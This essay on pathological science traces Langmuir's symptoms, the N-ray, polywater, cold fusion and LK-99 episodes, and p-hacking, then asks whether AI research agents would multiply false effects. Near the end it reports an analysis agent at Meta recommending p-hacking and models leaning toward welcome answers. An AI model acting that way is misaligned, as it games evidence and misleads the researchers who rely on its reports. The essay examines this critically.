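# Would automated AI research amplify or dispel pathological science?

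## What pathological science is, and what would count as more or less of it

Pathological science is research in which honest investigators come to believe in an effect that does not exist. The phrase comes from Irving Langmuir, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at General Electric. He gave a talk on "the science of things that aren't so" at the company's Knolls laboratory on 18 December 1953 but never published it. R. N. Hall transcribed the talk from a poor disk recording, and General Electric distributed the transcript as a company report, Langmuir's *Pathological Science* (1968). It became widely read only when the magazine Physics Today printed it as Langmuir and Hall's *Pathological Science* (1989).

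Since 2024, AI systems have been able to plan a study, run it and write it up as a paper. They can also re-run other people's work and look for mistakes in it. Whether they will leave science with more or fewer of the effects Langmuir described depends partly on what one counts.

### Langmuir's cases and his six symptoms

Langmuir saw the first of his cases himself. In 1929 Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes, physicists at Columbia University, believed that alpha particles captured electrons only when the electrons moved at certain exact speeds. They controlled the speed with a voltage that had to be set to within a hundredth of a volt. Barnes measured the capture by sitting in a dark room and counting faint flashes on a screen. When Langmuir visited, he whispered to the assistant at the voltage dial to change the setting without letting Barnes know. From then on, Barnes's counts bore no relation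 to the voltage. Barnes immediately explained this by saying that the tube was "gassy". Davis presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences anyway, and the two men did not report until 1931 that they could not reproduce it.

Langmuir did not doubt their honesty. The two had unknowingly been keeping doubtful readings that fitted the theory and discarding those that did not. He therefore defined pathological science as "cases where there is no dishonesty involved" but where subjective effects, wishful thinking or judgements at the threshold of perception lead people to false results. He listed six symptoms.

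1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not enlarge it. (Ten bricks supposedly storing N-rays, a radiation announced in France in 1903, worked no better than one.)
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or shows up only over very many measurements. (This gives people reasons to throw readings out.)
3. The proponents claim great accuracy. (Barnes expected to beat the spectroscopists at measuring a basic constant of atomic physics.)
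4. They offer fantastic theories contrary to experience. (Davis held that an electron need not be present for an alpha particle to capture it, since its wave was enough.)
5. They meet criticism with excuses made up on the spot. (The gassy tube.)
6. Supporters grow to about half of those involved and then dwindle to nothing. (Critics cannot reproduce the effect; only supporters can.)

Denis Rousseau, a chemist who had worked on polywater, a supposed new form of water, reduced the list of six to two in *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992). The two were a barely detectable effect and a readiness to disregard accepted theory. He added a third that he thought the most important: the investigator never runs the one experiment that could disprove the claim.

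Fraud is easy to distinguish from all this in principle, because the fraudster knows the effect is not there. Rousseau thought deliberate fraud was rare and blamed most errors in science on self-delusion and the sloppiness that goes with it. In *Toward a general theory of pathological science*, Turro uses "pseudoscience" to mean irrational or mystical thinking presented as science, which was never rigorous. Davis and Barnes, by contrast, were trained physicists doing what looked like normal work. The astrophysicist Peter Sturrock would also exclude what he called "heretical science", meaning topics such as flying saucers whose support comes largely from outside the scientific community. He therefore takes extrasensory perception off Langmuir's list in his letter in *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'* (1990), a set of replies to the Physics Today printing.

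Ordinary error, such as misreading an instrument, is harder to separate from pathological science. Turro places the boundary where an investigator moves too early from scrutiny to advocacy, which seems about right, though it is a matter of degree. People usually drop an ordinary error when someone points it out, but some come to defend a pathological one.

### The objection that good science has the same symptoms

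The chemist Henry Bauer has objected that Langmuir's symptoms fit good science too. In *Anomalistics, Pseudo-Science, Junk Science, Denialism* (2014), he holds that no universal and impartial formula separates good science from bad, and that the judgment depends entirely on the details of the case.

In another of the *Second Opinions on 'Pathological Science'* letters, Christopher Cooper went through Langmuir's symptoms one by one. He argued that weak effects that emerge only over many observations are everywhere in contemporary experiments, and that a rule against them would exclude a very large part of the work. "Fantastic theories" could equally be called "exciting new theories". Any scientist defending a favourite idea, orthodox or not, improvises answers to critics, and a claim that splits the field in half is simply controversial. Cooper thought only the first symptom, an effect whose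 size does not depend on the strength of its cause, had real diagnostic value, but he pointed out that even this would cast suspicion on the Michelson–Morley experiment and the discovery of superconductivity. He also noted that Langmuir's main example of a silly theory, in which an electron is captured through its wave, looks like an ordinary description of quantum tunnelling in the language of the time.

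A member of Langmuir's audience had raised much the same point in 1953, citing relativity, whose evidence included a tiny bending of starlight near the sun. Langmuir answered that time is the test. When physicists first proposed that X-rays were waves, people had to keep an open mind, but within three or four years physicists were measuring the wavelengths precisely. False effects, he said, "hang fire". This reply is weak as it stands, because the test works only in hindsight and speed alone does not separate real effects from false ones. Langmuir conceded that first point, and also that N-rays and the Davis–Barnes effect collapsed suddenly. The difference is that the X-ray measurements became more precise as people worked on them.

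Cooper gave a better reply to his own objection when he wrote that each symptom is innocent alone, but several together in one experiment "should raise serious doubts". Rousseau's third trait is better still, because outsiders can observe it during the dispute. They can check whether anyone has run the experiment that could refute the claim, and whether the proponents accepted the result. The Skeptic's Dictionary likewise describes the sign to watch for as a lack of interest in having one's theory proved wrong, combined with an instant answer to every objection.

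The symptoms are grounds for examining a claim more closely, but poor grounds for dismissing it. Langmuir himself may have made this mistake with the parapsychologist J. B. Rhine's card-guessing experiments. K. Ramakrishna Rao quoted a 1938 newspaper report in which Langmuir admitted to finding nothing wrong with the experiments yet felt that they had every indication of being wrong. Rao also showed from Rhine's publications that Rhine had reported a negative series which Langmuir implied he had hidden. Rao had a stake in the matter, since he directed the foundation that Rhine had started. But even if Rhine's effect is unreal, as nearly all scientists think, the case shows the danger of judging a claim by a list of symptoms.

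### From flashes in the dark to p-values

Few researchers now count flashes by eye. But the habit Langmuir described, of keeping or dropping marginal data depending on how well it fits a theory, survives in statistical analysis, where researchers can measure it.

The p-value of a result is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no effect. Researchers customarily call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. They thereby accept that a single test, fixed in advance, will come out significant about one time in twenty on null data, meaning data built or chosen so that the true effect is zero.

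But researchers don't have to run just the single test. An analysis involves choices about the sample, variables, controls, model and test, and a complete set of these choices is called a specification. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) imagine a researcher who thinks that Democrats and Republicans will perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. The pattern might appear only among men, which fits the theory if men are more ideological, or only among women, which fits if women are more sensitive to context. The survey records party on a seven-point scale, so the researcher must also decide where to divide it and what to do with independents. If there are three defensible samples, three ways to code party, four sets of controls and two tests, there are already 72 specifications of one hypothesis.

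A p-value can be taken at face value when the researcher has preregistered, that is, fixed and published the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data. A researcher who p-hacks instead analyzes the data in many ways and reports one result because it is significant. Gelman and Loken doubt that most researchers do this. They think the more common problem is forking paths, where a researcher runs just one test but the choice of test depends on the data. Had the data been different, the same honest person would have run a different and equally reasonable test. Collins's teaching text, *P-hacking and the garden of forking paths*, classifies this as p-hacking without intent, but the difference matters for detection because only p-hacking leaves discarded results behind.

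The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement on p-values warned that nobody can draw valid conclusions from them without at least knowing how many analyses the researchers conducted, and which. Gelman (2016) replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that even this is not enough, because one must also know what the researchers would have done with different data. Anyone with access to an AI system can test this by running it on null data a thousand times and counting how often it reports an effect, whereas for a human researcher the question is hypothetical.

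If a researcher runs k independent tests on null data, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^k. That chance is 23% with 5 tests, 64% with 20, and 99% with 100.

Real specifications are not independent. They share most of their data, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 100 specifications that always agree amount to one test, and the chance stays at 5%. If the 100 fell into five families, identical within each family and independent between them, the chance would be 23%, as for five independent tests. For ordinary two-sided tests whose statistics follow a joint normal distribution, the formula gives an upper limit on this chance, whatever the correlations. The limit does not hold when a specification is biased, for example because it omits a variable that affects both the cause and the outcome. Such a specification may have a false-positive rate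 far above 5% on its own, and a search for significance will tend to find it.

Gelman and Loken add that all of this would matter little if the real differences were large, the samples large and the measurements precise. It becomes a problem when effects are small and noisy. Langmuir, using almost no statistics, had also seen the danger in such effects.

### What an AI research agent is

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act, look at the result and act again. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as a research agent if it, rather than a person, chooses the next step in at least one stage of research. By late 2026 some agents cover every stage. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, ran a system five times in a row on a laptop, and each time it went from forming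 its own question to a revised paper with no human input on the research. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a scope but no ideas. Within weeks they had notes, drafts and proofs that they expect to need months to review, and they had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Some of the proofs went through a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step, which leaves little room for wishful thinking. Most empirical research has no equivalent check, and the next best thing is the execution log, the full record of what an agent ran, including the results it did not report. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

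### Counting false effects

Langmuir's definition depends on the investigator's state of mind, and it is far from clear what it would mean for an AI agent to be honest and self-deceived. Counting false effects avoids this problem. These are reported effects that are not real, whether they came from misperception, contamination, chance or selective analysis. A false effect misleads readers in the same way whether a human or an AI produced it.

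The number in circulation then follows from simple bookkeeping:

false effects in circulation = rate of entry × average time until rejection

This is Little's law from queueing theory, which holds for long-run averages in a steady state. If 10 false effects enter a field each year and each lasts 5 years, 50 are in circulation at any time. If 100 enter each year and each lasts 6 months, 50 are still in circulation. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how AI could produce more false results and still leave science with fewer of them, so evidence about production alone cannot settle the question.

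The order of events also matters. Suppose the number of new effects rises from 10 a year to 100 while effects still last 5 years. For the next five years, 100 enter and 10 leave each year, so the stock grows from 50 to 500. Faster checking later would reduce the stock again, but people would have relied on the extra effects in the meantime.

An average lifetime can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose 100 false effects enter the literature each year, and 95 are caught within a month while 5 survive for twenty years. The average lifetime is only about 13 months, but about 108 false effects are in circulation at any time, and 100 of them are the long-lived kind. A twenty-year lifetime is plausible, since Langmuir thought the kind of effect he described sometimes lasted "fifteen or twenty years". A checker that removed only the easy errors would barely reduce the number in circulation.

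Dating a rejection is harder than the formula suggests. Fred Allison announced a magneto-optical method of chemical analysis in 1927, and chemists used it to claim the discovery of several elements. The American Chemical Society eventually stopped accepting papers on it. But in a 1968 epilogue to Langmuir's talk, Hall reported that Allison was still working on the effect with students and that a university group was studying it on an Air Force contract. The sensible date is when most of the field stopped relying on the effect, which historians can disagree about.

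"More" pathological science can also mean either a higher count of false effects or a higher share of research that reports them. Hall expected the incidence of pathological science to grow at least in proportion to scientific activity. If growth is exactly proportional, ten times the research brings ten times the false effects, but a paper picked at random is no more likely to report one. The share matters to someone choosing which paper to trust, while the count matters to someone who must check every claim on a subject.

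### Real effects that scientists reject

A field could avoid accepting any false effects by accepting no claims at all. We therefore need a separate measure of the opposite error, which counts the real effects that scientists wrongly reject and weights each by the time until they accept it. Suppose that scientists check 1,000 surprising claims, of which 100 are real. A check that rejects 95% of the false claims and 20% of the real ones would let through 45 false effects and 80 real ones, and reject 20 real ones. A stricter check would let through fewer false effects but reject more real ones. Turro lists high-temperature superconductivity and the football-shaped carbon molecule C60 among findings that mainstream scientists once thought completely implausible.

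Quasicrystals are the usual example. On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, working at a US government laboratory, saw in an electron microscope that the atoms of a metal alloy were packed in an orderly pattern that never repeated. Every textbook said that crystals repeat. *A remarkable mosaic of atoms* (2011), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of his Nobel Prize, reports that he lost his place in his research group for defending the finding. Linus Pauling, who held two Nobel Prizes, never accepted it. He told audiences that there were no quasicrystals, "only quasi-scientists", according to R&D World's *Quasicrystals discoverer wins Nobel chemistry prize* (2011).

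The details make this a milder case than the legend suggests. Shechtman was slow to believe the finding, and *Adversity, Quasicrystals and a Nobel* (Mihai, 2022) describes two years of checking before publication. The Journal of Applied Physics did reject the paper, but *Quasicrystal discovery bags 2011 chemistry Nobel* (Banks, 2011) says this was because it would not interest the journal's readers, which is different from disbelief. The paper came out in November 1984, and other laboratories soon began reproducing the finding, while Pauling was still mocking it. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal. The rejection was real, but it came from particular people. Shechtman had also done what Rousseau's pathological scientist avoids. According to the popular account that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2011) issued with the prize, he immediately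 checked for a twin crystal, two crystals grown together, which was the obvious way the pattern could be an illusion.

Cases like this are a biased sample, because historians can recognise a wrongful rejection only after somebody has reversed it. Nobody knows how many real effects researchers saw once, failed to defend and dropped for good. Any estimate of how many real discoveries stricter checking would prevent will therefore tend to be too low.

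## How scientists came to reject N-rays, polywater, cold fusion and LK-99

Judging whether AI agents would spread false effects or clear them away requires comparing them with human scientists. Four episodes from physics and chemistry are good evidence of how human scientists have done, because each claim was public, many laboratories tried to reproduce it, and nearly everyone now agrees on the answer. The quickest case was LK-99, which most of the field rejected in under four weeks, and the slowest is cold fusion, which still has supporters after more than 37 years.

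### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, published his first report of a new kind of radiation, according to *September 1904*, a short history from the American Physical Society. While trying to polarize X-rays, he had noticed an electric spark getting slightly brighter. He named the radiation N-rays after Nancy and soon reported it coming from gas lamps and many other sources. Observers nearly always looked for the rays by eye, sitting in a dark room and judging whether a small spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint had brightened slightly.

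Other scientists also reported seeing N-rays, but counts vary widely. The encyclopedia entry *Blondlot, René-Prosper* mentions at least fourteen. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, counts at least 30 confirming papers within a year. MIT Libraries' *Year 44* (2011) gives nearly 300 articles by 1906, 23 of them by Blondlot. Retellings sometimes treat all 300 as confirmations, but not every article about N-rays reported seeing them. Confirmations continued even though several leading physicists, including Lord Kelvin in Britain and Heinrich Rubens and Otto Lummer in Germany, tried to see the rays and failed.

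Robert Wood, an optics expert from Johns Hopkins University, visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904. His letter in Nature of 29 September, which Hines reprinted, is famous for describing how he tested Blondlot's N-ray spectrum. Blondlot used an aluminium prism to spread the N-rays into a spectrum, and found its bright lines by moving a thin strip of phosphorescent paint across it. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the lines in the same places.

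Wood gave this trick only half a sentence, and his other tests were at least as damaging. He asked his hosts to watch the spark and say when he put his hand in the path of the rays. They were never right, and they reported changes while his hand was still. He replaced a steel file that supposedly emitted N-rays with a piece of wood, and Blondlot's colleague still saw a dim clock face become clearer. He also asked them to work out from the screen which way round he had placed the prism, and they failed all three times. Someone guessing would do that badly one time in eight, so these trials would mean little if Blondlot had claimed only a faint statistical tendency. But he claimed to locate the lines to within a tenth of a millimetre, so he should have been able to tell which side they were on.

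Blondlot's best evidence was photographs, which seem not to rely on the observer's eyesight. Wood watched the experimenter build up two images of a spark, one with the rays and one without. The experimenter slid the plate holder back and forth by hand every five seconds, and he knew which image was which. Holding the plate a fraction of a second longer on one side each time would have produced the effect. The spark's brightness also fluctuated by about 25% on its own.

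After Wood's letter the flow of confirmations nearly stopped. The historian Mary Jo Nye, quoted by Hines, found that the French Academy received only one more in the following years. The editors of the Revue scientifique, a French journal, had opened their own inquiry in 1904. They offered Blondlot a test with two identical sealed boxes, one containing steel, which was supposed to emit the rays, and the other containing lead. He declined, saying the phenomena were too delicate. In October 1907 The Spectator reported that a French author had conceded what British and German critics had been saying. Blondlot seems never to have conceded this himself.

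### Polywater

Polywater was a different kind of mistake, because the liquid in the experiments really was unusual. In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin, working in the provincial Soviet city of Kostroma, condensed water vapour in hair-thin glass tubes. After a few weeks the liquid had separated into two parts, the lower one denser than water. Boris Deryagin, the director of a leading institute in Moscow, gradually absorbed the research into his own. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), he was looking for a problem that might win him a Nobel Prize.

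His group reported that the liquid froze at about −40°C and boiled near 200°C. *Cluster Structure Of The Anomalous Liquid Water* (Bolander and Kassner, 1969) lists other properties he claimed, including a viscosity fifteen times that of water. Researchers could measure these properties under a microscope, but they had far too little of the liquid for an ordinary chemical analysis, so they knew almost nothing about what was in it.

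When Deryagin spoke at a conference in Nottingham in 1966, the only British scientist to take much interest was Brian Pethica of Unilever, whose laboratory followed the Soviet recipe and confirmed the findings three years later. His team guessed that silicates were dissolving out of the glass, which was roughly the right sort of explanation, but doubted it because Deryagin had used quartz tubes. Then on 27 June 1969, Ellis Lippincott, a well-known spectroscopist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues published in Science a spectrum that matched no known substance. They had found traces of sodium and silicon but thought the amounts too small to matter. They proposed that the water molecules had joined into a honeycomb, and called the substance polywater.

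A rush of publications on polywater followed. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 20 in 1968, 55 in 1969, 132 in 1970 and 129 in 1971. The annual count had fallen to 13 by 1973. His total for 1962 to 1974 is 445, whereas Elton and Spencer (2020), in *Pathological Water Science*, use other bibliographies and give more than 500. Both totals include papers that argued against polywater, so they measure attention rather than belief.

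In March 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto of Bell Labs reported that their samples were full of sodium, chloride and other contaminants. When Rousseau aimed a laser at one sample, it turned dark brown, which pure water could not do. Asked at a Lehigh University symposium that year about the impurities other laboratories were finding, Deryagin replied, "I can't be responsible for the results that are bad and not by us." Lippincott said at the same meeting that he was having trouble repeating his own results. Rousseau then played handball, wrung out his T-shirt and found that the sweat's spectrum looked like that of polywater.

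By then Deryagin's critics had also challenged him to let someone impartial analyse his material. He agreed, and gave 25 samples to another institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* reported in October 1970 that the institute had found the samples badly contaminated with organic compounds, including some found in human sweat. Deryagin did not concede until August 1973, in Nature, that impurities explained polywater's properties. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that he now agreed with his former opponents.

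The laboratories that confirmed polywater had mostly reported their measurements correctly, but the procedure they copied also contaminated their samples. Replicating a result many times shows that the procedure produces it, but not necessarily why.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They passed a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, using an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain. *Cold fusion*, a page from the international hot-fusion project ITER, notes that the two men did not release a detailed protocol but that Fleischmann's standing as an electrochemist gave the claim credibility.

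The measurement was harder than it sounds. The current splits heavy water into gas, which bubbles out of an open cell and carries energy away. Experimenters had to correct for this:

excess power = measured heat + (1.527 volts × current) − electrical power in

The middle term is the power that goes into splitting the water, and the formula is correct only if all the gas escapes. If some of it recombines inside the cell, it releases its energy as heat, which then appears in the result as excess. A hypothetical cell running at 4 volts and half an ampere draws 2 watts, of which 0.76 should leave with the gas. If a fifth of the gas recombines, the experimenter will find 0.15 watts too much, an apparent excess of nearly 8% of the input power without any fusion.

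The US Department of Energy asked a panel to investigate. The panel's final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), found that most of the claimed heat excesses were much smaller than this correction. Experimenters could avoid the correction by using a closed cell, which is designed to recombine all the gas, and most who did found no excess heat. Among groups with published or submitted papers, five reported excess heat and thirteen did not. Unpublished reports were more evenly split, with eleven groups seeing heat or bursts of it in some cells and thirteen seeing none.

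Physicists had a stronger objection, based on Fleischmann and Pons's own numbers. By the known reactions, one watt of deuterium fusion should release about a trillion neutrons a second, but the pair reported about a billion times fewer than their reported heat required. This objection did not depend on anyone else's skill at building cells.

Most of the field quickly rejected cold fusion. The panel's draft called the evidence "not persuasive" in July 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research* reported, and the panel kept that judgement in its final version in November. But it could not explain some sporadic bursts of heat, and it favoured modest funding for careful experiments.

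A smaller community kept working on cold fusion. Ackermann counted 1,309 publications from 1989 to 2001, with the annual number falling from 320 in 1990 to 20 in 2001. Some members of this community persuaded the government to look again, and the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarises the comments of 18 reviewers. They were about evenly split on whether the excess heat was real, a much more favourable result than cold fusion's reputation would suggest. But two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, and only one found it convincing. Most reviewers also said that the effects were not repeatable and had not grown in more than a decade of work, a lack of progress that fits Langmuir's phrase "hanging fire".

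Google then paid about $10 million for a re-examination, according to *Google Funds Cold Fusion Research; Results Still Negative*. The University of British Columbia's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that about 30 researchers took part. Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues' Nature paper, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), found no evidence of the effect. The team also tested a later variant of the claim, using 420 samples of nickel powder, according to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). The negative result deserves extra weight because the team began by thinking that the dismissal might have been premature, and a positive finding would have made them famous. Even so, they thought that nobody had yet credibly produced the conditions that some of the claims require. A US government workshop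 in November 2021 included a talk on the two earlier verdicts, ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021).

### The experimenter's regress

The 1989 panel said it could not settle the question because even the strongest proponents said that the experiments did not work reliably, for unknown reasons. A good experiment that found no effect therefore "can be discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons".

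The sociologist Harry Collins had already named this problem the experimenter's regress in his book *Changing Order* (1985). A teacher can tell when a student has made a mistake in a textbook experiment because the right answer is known, but at the frontier of research nobody has the answer. To find out whether cold fusion is real, someone has to build a good cell, meaning one that shows cold fusion if it exists and shows nothing if it doesn't. But nobody can tell whether a cell is good without first knowing whether cold fusion is real. A failed replication therefore counts against an effect only for people who already accept that the replication was competent.

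Harry Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed from 1969 to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups found none, but their detectors differed from Weber's, and he had a technical answer to every criticism. Collins concluded that the experiments alone could not have settled the dispute, and that physicists ended it by negotiating whose work to trust.

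The philosopher of physics Allan Franklin disagreed, and he seems to be right. Weber had reported signals that reached his own detector and one in Rochester at the same moment. But the two laboratories turned out to have recorded times in different zones, so the "simultaneous" signals were about four hours apart. An analysis that finds coincidences between signals recorded four hours apart will also find them in unrelated data. Physicists could see that the analysis was flawed without knowing whether gravitational waves existed or whose detector was better.

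The critics of N-rays and polywater got around the experimenter's regress in much the same way, by examining the claimant's positive results instead of defending their own failures to replicate them. Before Wood's visit, believers could blame the Germans' failures on insensitive eyes, and Wood's hosts said the same of his eyes. But Wood tested Blondlot's own observers on their own apparatus. Deryagin could blame other people's dirty glassware until another Soviet institute analysed samples he had supplied.

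Cold fusion was harder to investigate because there were so few successes to examine. On its laboratory visits, the panel never saw a cell that was supposedly producing excess heat at the time. When groups that reported heat sent complete cells or materials to others, the recipients mostly could not confirm it. Proponents blamed the failures on the wrong palladium, too little current or too short a run, and the panel could still check these explanations. Groups that reported heat had used palladium from many sources, and some had reported it at low currents or within hours. Some failed experiments had used much higher currents. This evidence rules out the conditions that proponents had named, though not every possible hidden condition.

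### LK-99

LK-99 could easily have turned out like cold fusion. On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea posted two preprints about LK-99, a lead compound with some of its lead replaced by copper. They claimed that it was a superconductor, meaning that it carried current with no resistance, at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. All known superconductors need cold or enormous pressure. Their evidence included a steep drop in resistance as the sample cooled past about 105°C, and a video of a flake partly floating above a magnet.

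The recipe needed only common chemicals and a few days in a furnace, so laboratories and amateurs around the world tried it at once and posted their results. Some results seemed to support the claim. A Chinese group filmed a floating speck, and a theorist in California calculated that the material had a kind of electronic structure sometimes found in superconductors. Other groups found nothing, but people still hopeful about LK-99 could say these groups had failed to get the copper into the right places in the crystal.

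Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which LK-99's resistance dropped. The recipe also produces copper sulfide, which changes its crystal structure at about 104°C, causing a sharp change in its resistance. A group at the Institute of Physics in Beijing then measured copper sulfide alone and LK-99 that contained it. The resistance dropped in a similar way but did not reach zero, and the drop came at different temperatures on heating and on cooling, which is typical of a change in structure and not of a superconductor. By mid-August a group at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals without any sulfur, and these were insulators. Other experiments showed that ordinary magnetism could make a flake half float.

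Failed replications alone might have left the matter open for years. Excuses for those failures became pointless once critics could reproduce the original data from an impurity, as Rousseau had done with his sweat. The Korean team also helped by publishing a recipe and an exact temperature, which gave Jain details he could recognise.

### What blinding can and cannot catch

Wood's tricks, like Langmuir's whisper to the assistant at the voltage dial, were an improvised form of blinding, in which the person making a measurement or judgement does not know which result would support the hypothesis. In his letter Wood also proposed a proper blind test. N-rays supposedly could not pass through water, so a screen containing wet paper should block them. One person would prepare two sealed screens that looked the same, one with wet paper and one with dry, then choose a screen for each photograph and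 record the choice. A second person, who did not know the choice, would expose a dozen or more plates. If N-rays existed, the plates would match the record. Wood thought the test would take a day.

Physicists now apply the same idea to data analysis. Software adds a secret number to the result, and the researchers remove it only after they have decided which data to keep and how to correct them. Because they can't see the true result until then, they can't adjust the analysis to get the answer they expect. This guards against both deliberate p-hacking and the forking paths that Gelman and Loken describe, provided that nobody changes the analysis after the number is removed.

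Blinding would not have exposed the error in polywater. An observer who did not know which tube was which would still have found a dense, sticky liquid, because the liquid was real. Blinding would not have helped with LK-99 either, because the copper sulfide was really in the samples. To catch such errors, researchers have to identify what is in the sample or run a control that lacks the supposed cause. One such control for polywater was to use plastic tubes, which do not trap contaminants as glass does. Researchers who tried this never got any polywater.

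Outsiders ran the decisive tests, but they were hardly neutral. Wood admitted that he arrived doubtful, and Rousseau was one of polywater's loudest critics. Their bias mattered less than it might have, because others could check the tests without trusting the tester. Anyone could take a spectrum of sweat, for example. Wood's account of his three hours in Nancy is the hardest to check, since it rests on his word. He seems to have known this, and he asked why believers and sceptics could not run a series of experiments together, as two physicists who disagreed about another effect had done the year before.

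### What kept belief alive

Their proponents' reputations helped all three older claims. Blondlot had won prizes from the French Academy, Lippincott had built one of the two best spectrometers in the United States, and Fleischmann was among the world's leading electrochemists. Fedyakin, who had no reputation, got almost no attention until Deryagin took up his work. But reputation can also shorten an episode. Lippincott's retreat in 1970 probably hurt the case for polywater more than another failure by an unknown laboratory would have.

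The role of national rivalry is easier to overstate. Hines suggests that the French may have wanted a radiation of their own after a German discovered X-rays, and Nye also emphasizes regional and national pride. In 1969 the CIA was following Soviet polywater research while the Pentagon funded American work. Rivalry explains why people wanted the effects to be real and why money arrived quickly, but not who changed their minds. A French journal proposed the test that Blondlot refused, and a Soviet institute found the sweat in Deryagin's samples.

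Excuses did more to prolong the disputes. Wood's hosts blamed fatigue for the failures with the prism, and Barnes later blamed a gassy tube. Both excuses were possible, since tired observers and bad materials do make real experiments fail. Excuses become a problem when nobody tests them, for example by repeating the trial with rested observers.

| Episode | First announced | What turned most of the field | Time taken | What proponents did |
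|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Spring 1903 | Wood's visit, September 1904 | About 18 months | Blondlot never conceded |
| Polywater | 1962 | Contamination analyses, 1970–71 | 8 to 9 years, but under 2 from the Science paper | Deryagin conceded in 1973 |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | Failed replications and missing neutrons, by November 1989 | About 8 months | A small community continues |
| LK-99 | July 2023 | Copper sulfide and pure crystals, August 2023 | Under 4 weeks | Some of the team still defended it in 2024 |

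The polywater row suggests that false effects last longest when few people are checking them. Polywater lasted about seven years in near obscurity, but less than two once American laboratories began studying it. For the same reason, the table may not be typical of false effects. All four claims would have been revolutionary if true, so thousands of people had a reason to check them.

Elton and Spencer describe the Mpemba effect, in which hot water supposedly freezes faster than cold. A Tanzanian student, Erasto Mpemba, co-wrote a paper on it in 1969, and researchers published dozens of studies over the next two decades. Apparently none of these researchers tried to repeat an earlier study exactly. They used different water, containers and cooling methods, and did not agree on what would count as the effect. In 2010, more than forty years after Mpemba's paper, James Brownridge published experiments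 with sealed vials hanging in a vacuum, which showed that random differences between the vials could decide which froze first.

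## The case that automated research would multiply false effects

Polywater and the Mpemba effect suggest that false effects last longest when few people check them. A technology that produces claims much faster than people can check them should then leave science with more false effects. Different authors stress different parts of this worry, but the parts fit together into one argument with five premises:

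1. Trying another specification now costs almost nothing.
2. A language model can write a plausible rationale for any result, including the kind of ready excuse Langmuir described.
3. Developers train models on human approval, so the models lean toward welcome answers.
4. Agents produce results faster than anyone can test them.
5. Most agents are copies of a few models, so they share the same blind spots.

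AI systems would produce false effects more often because they can search for effects with little effort and tend to favor welcome answers. Each false effect would also last longer because failed tests would be easy to explain away, testing would be slow, and the systems would tend to miss the same errors. The two increases multiply, so if ten times as many false effects appeared each year and each lasted twice as long, there would eventually be twenty times as many in circulation.

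Researchers have already demonstrated that searching takes little effort and that rationales are easy to write. They have also observed a bias toward welcome answers, but they disagree about its cause. The claims that testing will fall behind and that the copies will make the same mistakes are mostly predictions.

### Cheap searches and ready explanations

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had each agent fit 100 specifications of one question and then choose one to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per specification. A human analyst who spent half an hour on each specification would need 50 hours. The chosen specification may use standard methods and sensible controls, so a reviewer who sees only the final report will struggle to tell that the agent picked it from 100.

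Companies have met the same problem. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that helps Meta staff analyse A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. They write that a search once limited by analysts' hours "now has no such brake". In several sessions the agent itself recommended p-hacking, for example by removing days with unfavourable readings.

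Automated analysis also makes honest work easier. The Meta agent traced a strange measurement to double counting in ten minutes, a job that would otherwise have taken about a day. Anyone who can run 100 specifications for under two dollars can also publish all 100, whereas lack of time used to be a decent reason for reporting only one. But a researcher who wants a positive result still has little reason to publish the other 99.

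AI can also quickly produce theories to explain results. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, started with 31,460 quantities from company accounts that might predict stock returns. They discarded duplicates and those with too little data, then put the remaining 17,074 through increasingly strict tests, which left 96 signals. A language model wrote three complete papers about each signal, each with a different economic theory for the same numbers. For the published version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), they used a newer model and asked for four papers on each of 95 signals. The pipeline produced all 380 in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. Researchers call inventing a hypothesis to fit known results HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the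 results are known", and Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that AI could industrialize it.

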